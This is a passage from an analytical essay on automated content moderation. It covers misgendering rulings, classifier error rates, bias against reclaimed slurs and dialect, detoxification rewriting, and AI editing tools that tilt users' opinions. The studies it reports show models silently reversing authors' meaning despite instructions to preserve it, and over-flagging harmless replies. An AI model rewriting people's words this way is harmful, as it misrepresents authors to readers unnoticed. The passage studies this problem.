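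The test also applies to rewriting. A rule such as "we may improve the tone of comments" would probably fail on legality, because commenters could not predict what would happen to their words. Sparing Dana an insult is a legitimate aim. But hiding the comment behind a click would also spare her, and would leave the author's words intact for anyone who opened it. A site would therefore struggle to show that a silent rewrite was necessary, even though the rewrite keeps more of the message visible.

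### The gender identity debate videos

The Oversight Board applied this test to two posts from 2024 by an account known for harsh anti-transgender content. The first, a Facebook video with about 43,000 views, shows a woman confronting a transgender woman in a women's bathroom at an American university. The caption calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and asks why "this" is tolerated. The second, an Instagram video with about 140,000 views, shows a transgender girl winning a state-level race. The caption names her and calls her a "boy who thinks he's a girl". Users reported both posts, Meta left them up, and in April 2025 a majority of the Board agreed with Meta.

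Meta's bullying policy forbids misgendering in some circumstances, but it protects a private adult only if she reports the post herself, which the woman in the bathroom had not done. Minors don't have to report it themselves, but they lose this protection if they are "voluntary public figures". Meta put the athlete in that category partly because she had spoken to a school newspaper the year before. The Board thought the interview was not enough to make her a public figure, but the majority thought her choice to compete at state level after earlier press coverage was. The minority said that entering a race is not the same as seeking fame. They argued that Meta's approach forces a child in her position to either give up her sport or face harassment.

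Under Article 19, the disagreement was about necessity. The majority looked for a direct and immediate connection between the posts and harm. They found that neither post called for violence or discrimination, and thought neither was likely to cause any. Access to bathrooms and sports is a matter of public debate, and freedom of expression covers offensive opinions about it. The majority also warned that suppressing such opinions drives the people who hold them to other platforms, where they mostly meet others who agree. Meta could instead use milder measures, such as keeping posts out of recommendations or limiting how people share them.

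The minority thought that only removal was adequate. More than a fifth of US hate crimes in 2023 had an anti-LGBTQIA+ motive, the account had a large following, and the Board's research linked its creator to several instances of harassment and threats. The minority argued that if Meta waited until violence was imminent, it would be too late to prevent the violence. It also argued that rules against hate speech protect expression, because vulnerable people need them in order to speak.

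The minority has good evidence that transgender people are in danger and that this account adds to the danger, but less evidence about what removing these two captions would prevent. Its case for removing the caption about the athlete is stronger, because people can argue about who should run in girls' races without naming a child, and public ridicule can hurt her even if nobody turns violent.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had urged the Board not to treat misgendering as a violation, because people dispute many other identities. It asked whether Protestants should be allowed to deny that Mormons are Christians, or Ukrainians to deny that Crimeans are Russian. These examples are a good reason to permit general claims about who belongs to a group. They are a weaker argument against a rule that protects a particular person from strangers who single her out, which is closer to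 what Meta's bullying policy does. Some members of the majority said Meta could choose a stricter rule on misgendering if it published the rule clearly and enforced it consistently.

The Board did not discuss rewriting, which would have been a poor solution here because the author chose the wording deliberately. If software changed "boy who thinks he's a girl" to "girl", the post would mean the opposite of what its author intended.

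### Does viewpoint-based moderation treat users unequally?

Moderation is viewpoint-based if it depends on the opinion in a post and not only on its topic or manner. According to a 2025 argument, such moderation violates users' equal opportunity for political influence. The idea is that citizens of a democracy should have a fair chance to persuade one another, and a lot of persuasion now takes place on a few large platforms. Suppose a site ranks comments so that each one in favour of a new bus lane reaches 500 readers and each one against it reaches 50. An opponent then has to write ten comments to reach as many readers as a supporter reaches with one.

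The ruling in *Moody* doesn't refute this. The majority held that a state may not correct the balance of opinion on a private platform. But a company can still have a moral duty that no government may enforce. The majority also acknowledged that the world would be better if people had more equal opportunities to speak.

There are good reasons to protect the platforms' freedom, though. A forum for bus enthusiasts should be able to turn away people who only want to abolish buses, because it would soon lose its purpose if it had to admit them. This argument is weaker for a platform that most of the country uses, since the people it turns away have few comparable places to go.

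Strict viewpoint neutrality also has awkward results for platforms of any size. Texas's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the state's law let a platform remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but not just the posts that supported it. A platform that did not want terrorist propaganda would also have to delete criticism of Al-Qaeda.

Leaving everything up doesn't guarantee equal influence either. The Oversight Board has noted that bullying can force people off a platform, which undermines their freedom of expression. If Dana stops commenting because people call her a moron every time, she loses political influence too.

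Many rules avoid this conflict because they restrict only how people express their opinions. Opponents of the bus lane can make all their arguments without the word "moron", so banning it is fair if the site enforces the ban against supporters too. Misgendering is a harder case because, for some authors, the choice of pronoun is itself the opinion. A ban leaves them free to argue about bathrooms and sport, but not to describe a transgender person in the words they think accurate. That restriction seems reasonable when they are targeting a private individual, but much less so in a general discussion.

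If equal influence is what matters, silent rewriting is an especially bad way to moderate by viewpoint. Suppose 100 comments support the bus lane and 100 oppose it, and the site acts on 20 of the opposing ones. If it removes them, readers see 100 comments in favour and 80 against. If it rewrites them as supportive, readers see 120 in favour and 80 against, and 20 people appear to support a bus lane they oppose. Softening the 20 comments would do less damage because readers would still count 100 opponents. But they would underestimate how strongly some of them felt.

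## How reliably can software find the text that should be changed or hidden?

A rule against insults or misgendering works only if the software applies it to the right posts. Software can easily find a forbidden word, but the same word can be an attack in one post and a quotation, a joke or a term of affection in another. Telling these apart often requires knowing who wrote the post, when, and about whom, and some of that isn't in the text.

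### How software misreads a post

Software that looks for misgendering has to work out who each pronoun refers to. If Sam uses "he", the sentence "Sam called his sister because she was ill" is fine, because "she" is the sister. Hossain and colleagues found mistakes of this kind when they tested software on texts about trans and non-binary celebrities. GPT-4 missed a tweet that used "he" for the actor Ezra Miller, who uses "they", and explained that no masculine or feminine words referred to Miller. A simple word-matching rule wrongly flagged a comment describing Chaz Bono, a trans man, as "a lovely man with a deep understanding of woman's difficulties". Some human annotators also marked a tweet as misgendering Miller when its "she" referred to somebody else, so the researchers had to revise their instructions and discard the early labels.

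People also repeat words they don't endorse. GPT-4 flagged a post that quoted a sentence about Elliot Page's transition in order to discuss whether the sentence made philosophical sense. It also flagged a question about whether Buck Angel, another trans man, should go to the women's changing room. The annotators did not count the question as misgendering, and it may well have been an argument against rules that would send him there.

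Software can also misjudge text when people's views, pronouns or language change over time. In one sentence from the test, the writer said they used to think of the rapper Lil Uzi Vert as a "he-man" but no longer did, and GPT-4 flagged the term even though the writer was rejecting it. Software given only Sam's current pronouns would treat the pronouns in a post from before he came out as errors. Word meanings also shift, and heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* notes that earlier machine-learning tools sometimes struggled with changes in everyday language and with satire. Irony is difficult because an insult can consist entirely of polite words, as in "Brilliant planning, Dana, only three crashes this week."

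Reclaimed slurs are perhaps the hardest case. "Queer" was long an insult, and many of the people it targeted now use it with pride, but others still use it as an insult. The difference may lie entirely in who is speaking, and a classifier that receives only the text does not have that information.

### The MisgenderMender benchmark

Hossain and colleagues built a dataset called MisgenderMender in 2024 to measure how often software makes mistakes when detecting misgendering. It has 3,790 texts about 30 public figures, and three crowd workers checked each text for misgendering. About 1,200 of the texts are X posts and 1,560 are YouTube comments. Language models wrote the other 1,032, partly in response to prompts meant to produce tricky wording. The researchers gave the language models under test each person's name, pronouns and former name, so they did not have to guess anyone's gender.

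They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. The word-matching rule caught 96.3% of the X posts that misgendered someone (recall), but only 22.7% of its flags were right (precision). An ordinary average of those numbers would be 59.5, but the F1 score is 36.7.

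GPT-4 had the highest F1 score on all three kinds of text. The last column below can be calculated from the other figures and the number of texts of each kind.

| Text | Share that misgenders | Precision | Recall | F1 | Acceptable texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X posts | 6.8% | 53.5% | 75.3% | 62.6 | about 5% |
| YouTube comments | 22% | 80.5% | 90.6% | 85.3 | about 6% |
| Model outputs | 25.5% | 42.7% | 80.6% | 55.9 | about 37% |

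GPT-4 classified 93.9% of the X posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 93.2%, so accuracy alone would have hidden most of the detection problem. Perspective's toxicity score caught only 2.5% of the misgendering on X, and its separate score for attacks on identity caught 43.2%. Neither score caught any of the misgendering in the model outputs, which was politely worded, because Perspective detected misgendering only when it came with other abuse.

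Software looked much better at correcting misgendering than at detecting it. When GPT-4 edited model outputs, it fixed the misgendering in 97% of cases and made unnecessary changes in 4.6%. A rule that swapped gendered words fixed it in 78.7% and made unnecessary changes in 28.1%. One sentence disagreed with people who think of the fashion model Andreja Pejić, a trans woman, as a man. The rule changed "man" to "woman", so the sentence then denied that she was a woman.

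However, the editing test used only texts that people had already confirmed as misgendering. Software working alone would also have to handle texts it had flagged by mistake. In the detection test, 57% of the model outputs that GPT-4 flagged contained no misgendering. It might have left many of these unchanged when editing, but the 97% figure doesn't measure that.

### Why rare violations produce so many false alarms

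In the table, GPT-4's flags were correct far more often on YouTube than on X, even though it wrongly flagged a slightly larger share of the acceptable texts on YouTube. This is mostly because misgendering was about three times as common in the YouTube comments, so there were more real cases to find and fewer acceptable texts to flag by mistake. GPT-4's higher recall on YouTube explains a little of the difference.

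Suppose a system catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts, which is roughly how GPT-4 did on X. If 68 of 1,000 posts are violations, the same rate as in the X sample, the system flags about 54 posts correctly (0.80 × 68) and about 47 wrongly (0.05 × 932). If only 10 of 1,000 posts are violations, the same system flags 8 correctly and about 50 wrongly.

| Violations per 1,000 posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Violations missed | Share of flags that are right |
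|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 176 | 39 | 44 | 82% |
| 68 | 54 | 47 | 14 | 54% |
| 10 | 8 | 50 | 2 | 14% |

The bottom row is probably more realistic. Hossain and colleagues found their X posts by searching for the names of trans and non-binary celebrities, including their former names. A random set of posts would presumably contain much less misgendering.

Whether it is good enough for 14% of flags to be correct depends on what happens to the flagged posts. If they go to a moderator, she reads 58 posts instead of 1,000, finds 8 of the 10 violations, and spends some time on 50 posts that she then leaves alone. If the software rewrites the flagged posts itself, it corrects the same 8 but also changes the words of 50 people who broke no rule.

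We can put this a little more exactly. Let b be the good done by acting on a real violation, h the harm done by acting on an acceptable post, and p the share of flags that are right. Acting on flagged posts does more good than harm when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × h, which means:

p > h / (b + h)

If a wrong flag in a moderator's queue does a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good, the system needs to be right only about 9% of the time, and even the bottom row meets that standard. If a wrong silent rewrite does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the standard rises to 80%, which only the top row meets, and only just. These weights are invented, and people will disagree about them, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would let software be wrong more often when it silently rewrites text than when it flags it.

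A moderator who opens 50 harmless posts will also notice that something is wrong with the software. After 50 silent rewrites, perhaps nobody will.

### Do newer models do better?

Models newer than GPT-4 are much better at most language tasks, but they may still flag many harmless comments. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, October 2026) compared seven language models with human raters. In its main dataset of 1.25 million news comments, 7.6% had been rated toxic by at least half of their raters. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled 22% toxic. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 27% toxic in a 5% sample.

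Given these figures, at most about 35% of Haiku's flags could agree with the crowd, even if Haiku caught every comment that the crowd thought toxic.

The crowd can be wrong, since raters often disagree and these raters saw each comment without the one it answered. But the models treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. A higher threshold could correct models that were merely stricter than people, but it did not remove this bias. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" and accepted the same sentence with "they". Among comments the crowd considered acceptable, it flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. All seven models had the bias, even when Yue and Vance let them flag only as many comments as the crowd had.

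A model could plausibly learn this because insults are often addressed to somebody, but so are most ordinary replies. A word like "you" appeared in 23% of the acceptable comments that opened a thread and 61% of those at least six replies down. As a result, toxicity rose as conversations went on according to Haiku's labels, but fell slightly according to the crowd's. Giving Haiku the comment being answered made the distortion worse. A news site that used these labels for moderation would presumably hide more harmless comments by people who talk to each other than by people who address nobody in particular.

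An overall measure of agreement with human raters would not have revealed any of this. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, it agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did. Yet Haiku's ratings showed toxicity rising through a conversation, while Gemma's ratings, like the crowd's, showed it falling. A site that chooses a model by its overall score could therefore choose the one whose mistakes are more lopsided.

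Preventing misgendering may be easier than detecting it afterwards. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) describes instructions developed with native speakers for 42 languages and dialects. Adding these to the prompt made GPT-4o misgender people much less in meeting summaries, without reducing the summaries' quality. When GPT-4o was used to check summaries for misgendering, its results did not always match native speakers' judgments. A developer can add such instructions to its own model's prompt, but a platform can't do this for text its users write, so it has to rely on detection.

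### Whose posts does software flag by mistake?

False positives are more worrying because they don't fall on everyone equally. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight systems and Perspective on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. The posts came from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), for which members of the targeted communities had judged whether each slur was reclaimed, assuming the author belonged to the group. No system reliably agreed with them. All the systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed.

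Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts, which suggests that a site may not be able to fix such mistakes by writing a clearer policy.

Most of the systems in this audit, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, so current models may do better. Some of the disagreement may also come from the scoring. Two systems could only report that a text was unsafe or harmful, and the audit counted that as calling the slur derogatory, even though a post can be unsafe for other reasons. But no model can infer the author's identity from a post that gives no hint of it. A system could ask for that information, but a record of who is gay or Black carries the same risk as a record of people's pronouns.

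Older classifiers have similar trouble with LGBTQ speech. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which presents a dataset of queer slang, tested two of them. Both gave their highest toxicity ratings to examples with reclaimed slurs, and some harmless slang scored equally high. One classifier rated gay men's slang most toxic and the other bisexual women's, so a platform that switched classifiers could silence a different group without changing its rules.

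Software can also misread dialect. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that training tools link common words in African American English, such as "imma" (I'm going to), with hate speech and threats. It also describes 2019 research inside Facebook which found that a proposed system for Instagram would have been 50% more likely to automatically disable a Black user's account than a white user's. *A Misogynistic Glitch?* (Golunova, 2025) argues that algorithms often restrict women's lawful replies to abuse, and cites studies in which moderation penalised Palestinians for place tags and catchphrases they commonly use.

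What counts as a mistake can vary between languages. Sitaram and colleagues point out that Spanish speakers use the masculine for a group of ten women and one man, so a detector built on English usage might flag ten cases of misgendering in a normal sentence. Turkish, by contrast, has no grammatical gender. In German, native speakers disagreed about whether to write an asterisk inside a noun to include all genders, so software that changed the spelling either way would favor one side.

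Haimson and colleagues also surveyed 909 American adults, asking whether a site had removed their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. 46% of trans respondents had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents, and 34% of conservatives had, compared with 25% of political moderates. Trans people and conservatives also lost accounts more often. Black respondents did not lose content significantly more often than white respondents, but 16% had lost an account, compared with 10% of white respondents.

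The groups lost different kinds of content. In a second survey of 207 people from at least one of these groups, conservatives more often described losing posts that were false, offensive or hateful, or that concerned Covid-19. One had written that he hated LGBT people. Trans participants more often described posts removed as "adult" although they seemed to follow the site's rules, such as a selfie with a taped chest that Tumblr's policy allowed. They also lost posts criticising dominant groups such as men or white people. Black participants more often lost posts about racism and racial justice.

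Unequal removal rates don't prove unequal accuracy. A group will lose more posts if software misclassifies them more often or if its members break the rules more often. Haimson and colleagues think the removals of conservatives' posts were mostly correct and that many of the other removals were mistakes or borderline cases. That is plausible but not well supported, because the researchers had only the participants' descriptions of the posts and, as they acknowledge, are all politically liberal themselves. Participants also attributed about 23% of the content removals to another user acting as a moderator, so software can't be blamed for all of them.

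### Meta's figures and its employees' account

Meta has better information about its own mistakes than any survey could provide. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content posted that quarter, far below the 5% in the worked example. But people posted hundreds of billions of items, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The rate can also jump because of a bug, and one in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

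Meta has been moving content review from people to language models. By June 2026, the models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). In November 2026, Meta told the Guardian that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations. heise online notes that these figures come from internal tests.

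Meta employees gave the same newspaper a different account, which Dupré (2026) summarises in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They called the change "a mess" and said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts that it should leave up. Some teams are half their former size, which makes mistakes harder to correct.

Both accounts could be true, because an average doesn't show where the mistakes fall. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes on a set of posts, 50 on routine spam and 50 on posts that depend on context. If the AI makes 27 mistakes on the spam and 60 on the rest, it makes 87 altogether, which is 13% fewer, but it makes 20% more on the posts that an employee would call nuanced. The staff see the cases that go wrong, but they can't tell us how common those cases are.

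Meta's own account of the change, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), reports that the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online and handle slang and cultural nuance better. But a system can cover a language and still misjudge posts in it, so error rates for each language, and for posts that quote or reclaim abusive words, would do much more to settle the disagreement.

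Some of the best-known failures of 2026 are weaker evidence that software misreads text than they seem. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a day of action. Meta eventually said that its security systems had reacted to an AI tool reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. If so, the software had not misread anything the movement wrote.

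In October 2026, the campaign of President Lula da Silva complained to Brazil's electoral court about Meta's treatment of his accounts. As Wallace reports, one of its examples was a comment about his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, that read "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", or "Flávio, future prisoner!!" Meta's automatic translation had rendered it as "Flávio future president!!" Anyone who relied on the translation would have thought the commenter supported Bolsonaro, when in fact he wanted Bolsonaro in prison.

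## Does an automatic rewrite keep the author's meaning?

When Meta's software translated "future prisoner" as "future president", it produced a fluent sentence that meant the opposite of the original. Software that rewrites abusive posts can fail in the same way, even if it has picked the right posts. Current systems are fairly good at removing offensive words but worse at keeping the author's meaning, and the usual tests often don't detect when that meaning is lost.

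### How text detoxification works

Text detoxification means rewriting an offensive text so that it is no longer offensive but keeps its meaning and reads naturally. For the bus-lane comment, "Dana, you are wrong, and so is everyone who voted for this bus lane" would be a decent rewrite.

Many systems learn from pairs of sentences, each with a toxic original and a version that a person has cleaned up. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, drew on a dataset of about 11,000 such pairs. They trained their models on a fifth of the training pairs, leaving out those whose two halves differed too much in meaning. They then switched to reinforcement learning, which needs no human rewrites. The model wrote four versions of each toxic sentence, and a program gave each version a reward:

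reward = w × non-toxicity + similarity

Non-toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the chance that the new sentence is acceptable. Another program measures similarity by turning both sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculating how close they are. The weight w sets how much non-toxicity counts. Training then made the model more likely to produce versions that scored above the average of the four, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

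To test the result, Yu and colleagues used three measures that are common in this field. Style accuracy (STA) is 1 if a classifier accepts the rewrite as non-toxic and 0 if it doesn't. Similarity (SIM) compares the rewrite with the original. Fluency (FL) is 1 if another classifier finds the grammar acceptable and 0 otherwise. The joint score multiplies the three for each sentence and averages the results:

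J = average of (STA × SIM × FL)

A rewrite that is still toxic or ungrammatical therefore scores nothing, and any other rewrite scores whatever its similarity is.

| Who or what rewrote the text | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained as above | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| YOPO, an earlier system | 82.3 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 62.6 |
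| DetoxLLM, an earlier system | 95.4 | 59.2 | 97.6 | 54.7 |

YOPO stays close to the original but leaves more of the abuse in. DetoxLLM's sentences are clean and fluent but often lose much of the meaning. The new model beats people on every measure, and Yu and colleagues suggest that such models could replace human annotators in building future datasets.

It is doubtful that the model really rewrites better than people do. The similarity measure compares the rewrite with the toxic original, so it favours changing few words, and a person can lose points for rephrasing a sentence well. The model was also trained on rewards very similar to two of the three measures in the test.

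### How a rewrite can score well and lose the point

For comparison, Yu and colleagues tested models that had seen only five sample rewrites. In one sample, the writer accuses the Catholic Church of being "more welcoming" to an unrepentant serial rapist than to a married gay person. The rewrite, "The church is full of unrighteous people", is polite and grammatical but drops the complaint about how the Church treats gay people. In another sample, the writer objects to racists' "unproven conclusions about us". The rewrite leaves out "about us", so readers no longer learn that the writer belongs to the group under attack.

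The instructions given with these samples could cause similar losses. They require the model to keep the author's viewpoint but also to remove or neutralise "politically sensitive material", and it is hard to do both when the viewpoint is political. A similarity score is a weak safeguard here because it measures how close two sentences are overall, not whether the missing part was a swear word or the main accusation.

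An automatic rewrite can remove the author's anger along with the insults. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who complains about a slow delivery using words like "trash" and "idiot". A keyword filter blocks the message. A rewriting model makes it so polite that the customer service agent misreads it. A better rewrite drops the insults but stays angry, so the agent understands there is a problem to fix.

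Wang and colleagues had 17 models rewrite 1,556 toxic Chinese texts. Every model averaged between 92 and 96 out of 100 for preserving content, but the share of polite rewrites ranged from about 5% to 22%. Llama 3 8B produced polite rewrites more than four times as often as OpenAI's o1, yet its content score was only 2.5 points lower. A company that checked only content scores would hardly notice this difference in tone. o1 kept the anger partly by leaving abuse in, since a classifier still rated 38% of its rewrites as toxic.

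Tone affected people's judgments much more than it affected the content score. When annotators compared 100 pairs of rewrites on how well they kept the author's intent and removed the abuse, they chose the rewrite that kept the emotion 79 times and the polite one 21 times.

These results come from relatively easy material. Wang and colleagues excluded hate speech because they considered it unsuitable for rewriting. The annotators then rejected 2,856 of the remaining 5,132 texts as too toxic to rewrite. They also corrected 1,085 of the 1,567 drafts they kept, although the model had instructions to preserve the emotional tone.

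### Can better scoring solve this?

In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 20 detoxification systems in nine languages. In every language, an older version of the joint score matched the human ratings less closely than the newer versions did. The older version measured fluency by counting short strings of letters that the rewrite shared with a human-written one, so a good rewrite in different words could score lower.

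*GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a newer score used in a 2025 competition. The score bases 60% of its similarity mark on closeness to a human rewrite and 40% on closeness to the original. This should help when a good rewrite needs very different words, but if the human rewrite misses the author's point, software will score higher for missing it too. For content preservation alone, Protasov and colleagues also found that comparing the rewrite with just the original matched human ratings best in five of the nine languages. They think detoxification tools should suggest changes and leave the final choice to the user.

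A deeper problem is that one number has to combine two conflicting aims. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had a small model rewrite 60 English texts in two ways. One version changed only the words that people had marked as harmful, and the other could change the whole sentence. Thirty-one people compared the versions without knowing which was which. They preferred the freer rewrite for 39 texts and the local edit for 15, with no clear winner for six.

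People who chose a local edit mostly said the other version changed too much or lost meaning. Those who chose the freer rewrite mostly said the local edit left too much harm in place or that the rewrite removed it better. On the half of the texts that Park classed as strongly offensive, the two methods nearly tied, 14 to 13. On the milder half, the freer rewrite won 26 to 1. Two AI judges also preferred the freer rewrites overall, but showed no such difference between strong and mild texts.

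Park then scored 30 of the pairs automatically. Local edits won 87% of the time when only similarity counted and 23% when only the drop in toxicity counted, so the winner depends largely on how the two are weighted.

*AraDetox* (2026) is more encouraging. Three native speakers judged rewrites of Arabic posts in several dialects and found that the rewrites largely kept the original claims, targets and stance. The annotators agreed well with each other. They rated whether the offence had gone, whether the meaning remained and whether the software had added anything, but they did not rate anger or emphasis separately.

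### Does it help to ask for a smaller change?

A model told to change as little as possible can still reverse an author's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested minimal edits on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, all written before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that America might not be ready because the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". When asked to correct only the grammar, Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks "do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the reason contradicted the conclusion. It also deleted the student's "perhaps".

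The models had received an expert's advice on improving each essay, which may have led them to do more than fix grammar. But the students changed the meaning much less when they revised their own essays after the same advice. Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns, which made the essays sound less personal.

Röttger and colleagues found a similar problem with political opinions. Paragraphs that AI wrote from people's notes made those people seem 7.4 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs they wrote themselves. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's stance narrowed the gap to 6.2 points, a change that could easily be chance. Generating several paragraphs and using a model trained on readers' ratings to pick the least distorted one reduced it to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI's paragraph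 to their own only 49% of the time, down from 59%, so a company that wants people to like its writing tool has some reason not to fix the distortion.

### Nine models and 13 contested topics

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that the distortions often lean in a consistent direction, so they may not cancel out across a whole site. They tested nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families on 13 topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism, climate change, nuclear energy and Donald Trump.

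The models were asked either to improve a real Twitter post or to turn an argument from the web into a post. Every prompt included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". The requests were ordinary, such as "Improve the following post" or "Make the following post more engaging", and each model answered each request five times.

Five classifiers then scored the opinion in every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Each compared the text's embedding with the average embedding of posts that people had labelled for or against the topic. The final score was an average of the five, weighted towards the more accurate classifiers. This method sorted about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the web arguments correctly. The shift caused by an edit was the score after the edit minus the score before it.

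For the main analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues left out edits that moved a post to the opposite side, since a user would probably notice the change and refuse to publish the post. The remaining edits still shifted posts in consistent directions. Google's Gemma 3 12B moved posts towards "in favour" on five of the six Twitter topics and against atheism on the sixth. The other models mostly shifted posts the same way.

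The table below gives the share of texts that changed sides for Gemma and for GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study. For gun control and the death penalty, the models were writing posts from arguments, and for the other topics they were improving posts.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | Luna: against → in favour | Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
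| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Luna changed far fewer opinions, and its changes on atheism leaned slightly the other way. But it turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts that scored as supporting gun control.

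Some of these changes are obvious. One Twitter user mocked a UN post with "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and the hashtag #climatechangehoax. Ministral rewrote the sarcasm as a sincere statement that thinning Arctic ice was alarming, and changed the hashtag to #ClimateAction. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post with the hashtag #AbortionIsMurder into one with #ProChoice.

Other changes may be smaller than the scores suggest. If opponents of feminism tend to write more rudely than supporters, a classifier that compares whole texts could score a politer version of the same objection as more supportive. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not ask people to check the scores, and they suggest that future work should. Classification errors probably also account for some of the flips, though only very lopsided errors could produce 61% in one direction and 0.4% in the other.

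A company can't reliably predict these shifts by asking a model for its opinions, so it would have to test the edits directly. The views in the models' answers correlated moderately (0.41) with the direction of their edits. On atheism, however, the models gave positive answers but tended to edit posts against it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues were thinking of LinkedIn, which offered AI help with improving posts for more than two years. According to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*, the company had once promoted its "rewrite with AI" button on every post. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that LinkedIn replaced the feature in July 2026 with a proofreader that is supposed to leave the user's voice alone. LinkedIn announced this together with a way to report posts that seem to be low-quality AI writing, so it was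 apparently worried mainly about inauthentic posts, not shifts of opinion. The researchers did not test LinkedIn's own tool. A proofreader is a sensible replacement, but the student's essay shows that even a grammar correction needs checking.

### One sentence in X's instructions

Software can also affect how readers understand a post without changing its words. The social network X has an "Explain this post" button that asks its AI model, Grok, for background. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature by running X's published instructions on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok made three short claims about each post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another AI model judged which side each claim supported.

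For posts in favour of abortion rights, 35% of the claims supported the author's side and 10% opposed it. For posts against abortion rights, most claims supported the author's side and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated answers about the same post, Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a post against abortion rights than one in favour.

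The researchers removed the four guidelines in X's instructions one at a time. The third guideline, which added about 20 points to the gap, was "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think regardless of what others will say.) Without this guideline, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance.

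This is good evidence that one sentence in a prompt can bias a feature politically, whether or not anyone at X intended it. It is weaker evidence about what X's users generally see, because the test covered one topic and 78 posts from 2016. But someone could just as easily put such a sentence into the instructions for a rewriting tool, where readers would have no original post to compare with the result.

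### How small edits could add up

A slight shift in each post might seem harmless. To see what could happen when many people read and answer edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues describe an AI edit with a simple formula:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here x is the author's opinion, from 0 (completely against) to 1 (completely in favour), and f(x) is the opinion readers see in the edited post. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the weight the author's own opinion keeps, and ν (nu) is the opinion towards which the AI pulls every post. The edit doesn't change an opinion that already equals ν.

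They add this edit to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a well-known model of how people influence each other. In each round, people combine their initial opinion with the opinions they read:

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion of the people they follow

The symbol λ (lambda) is stubbornness, the weight people give to their own initial view. The average can count some people more than others.

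Suppose everyone in a town starts out neutral about the bus lane, at 0.5. They give their initial view a weight of λ = 0.2, and an AI tool edits all their posts with m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8. The first edited posts express:

f(0.5) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53

Hardly anyone would notice a change of 0.03. But after people read posts at 0.53, their opinion becomes 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. The AI then moves their next posts from 0.524 to about 0.552, and reading those posts raises their opinion to about 0.541.

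The process settles when a round no longer changes anyone's opinion:

x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08) = 0.164 + 0.72x

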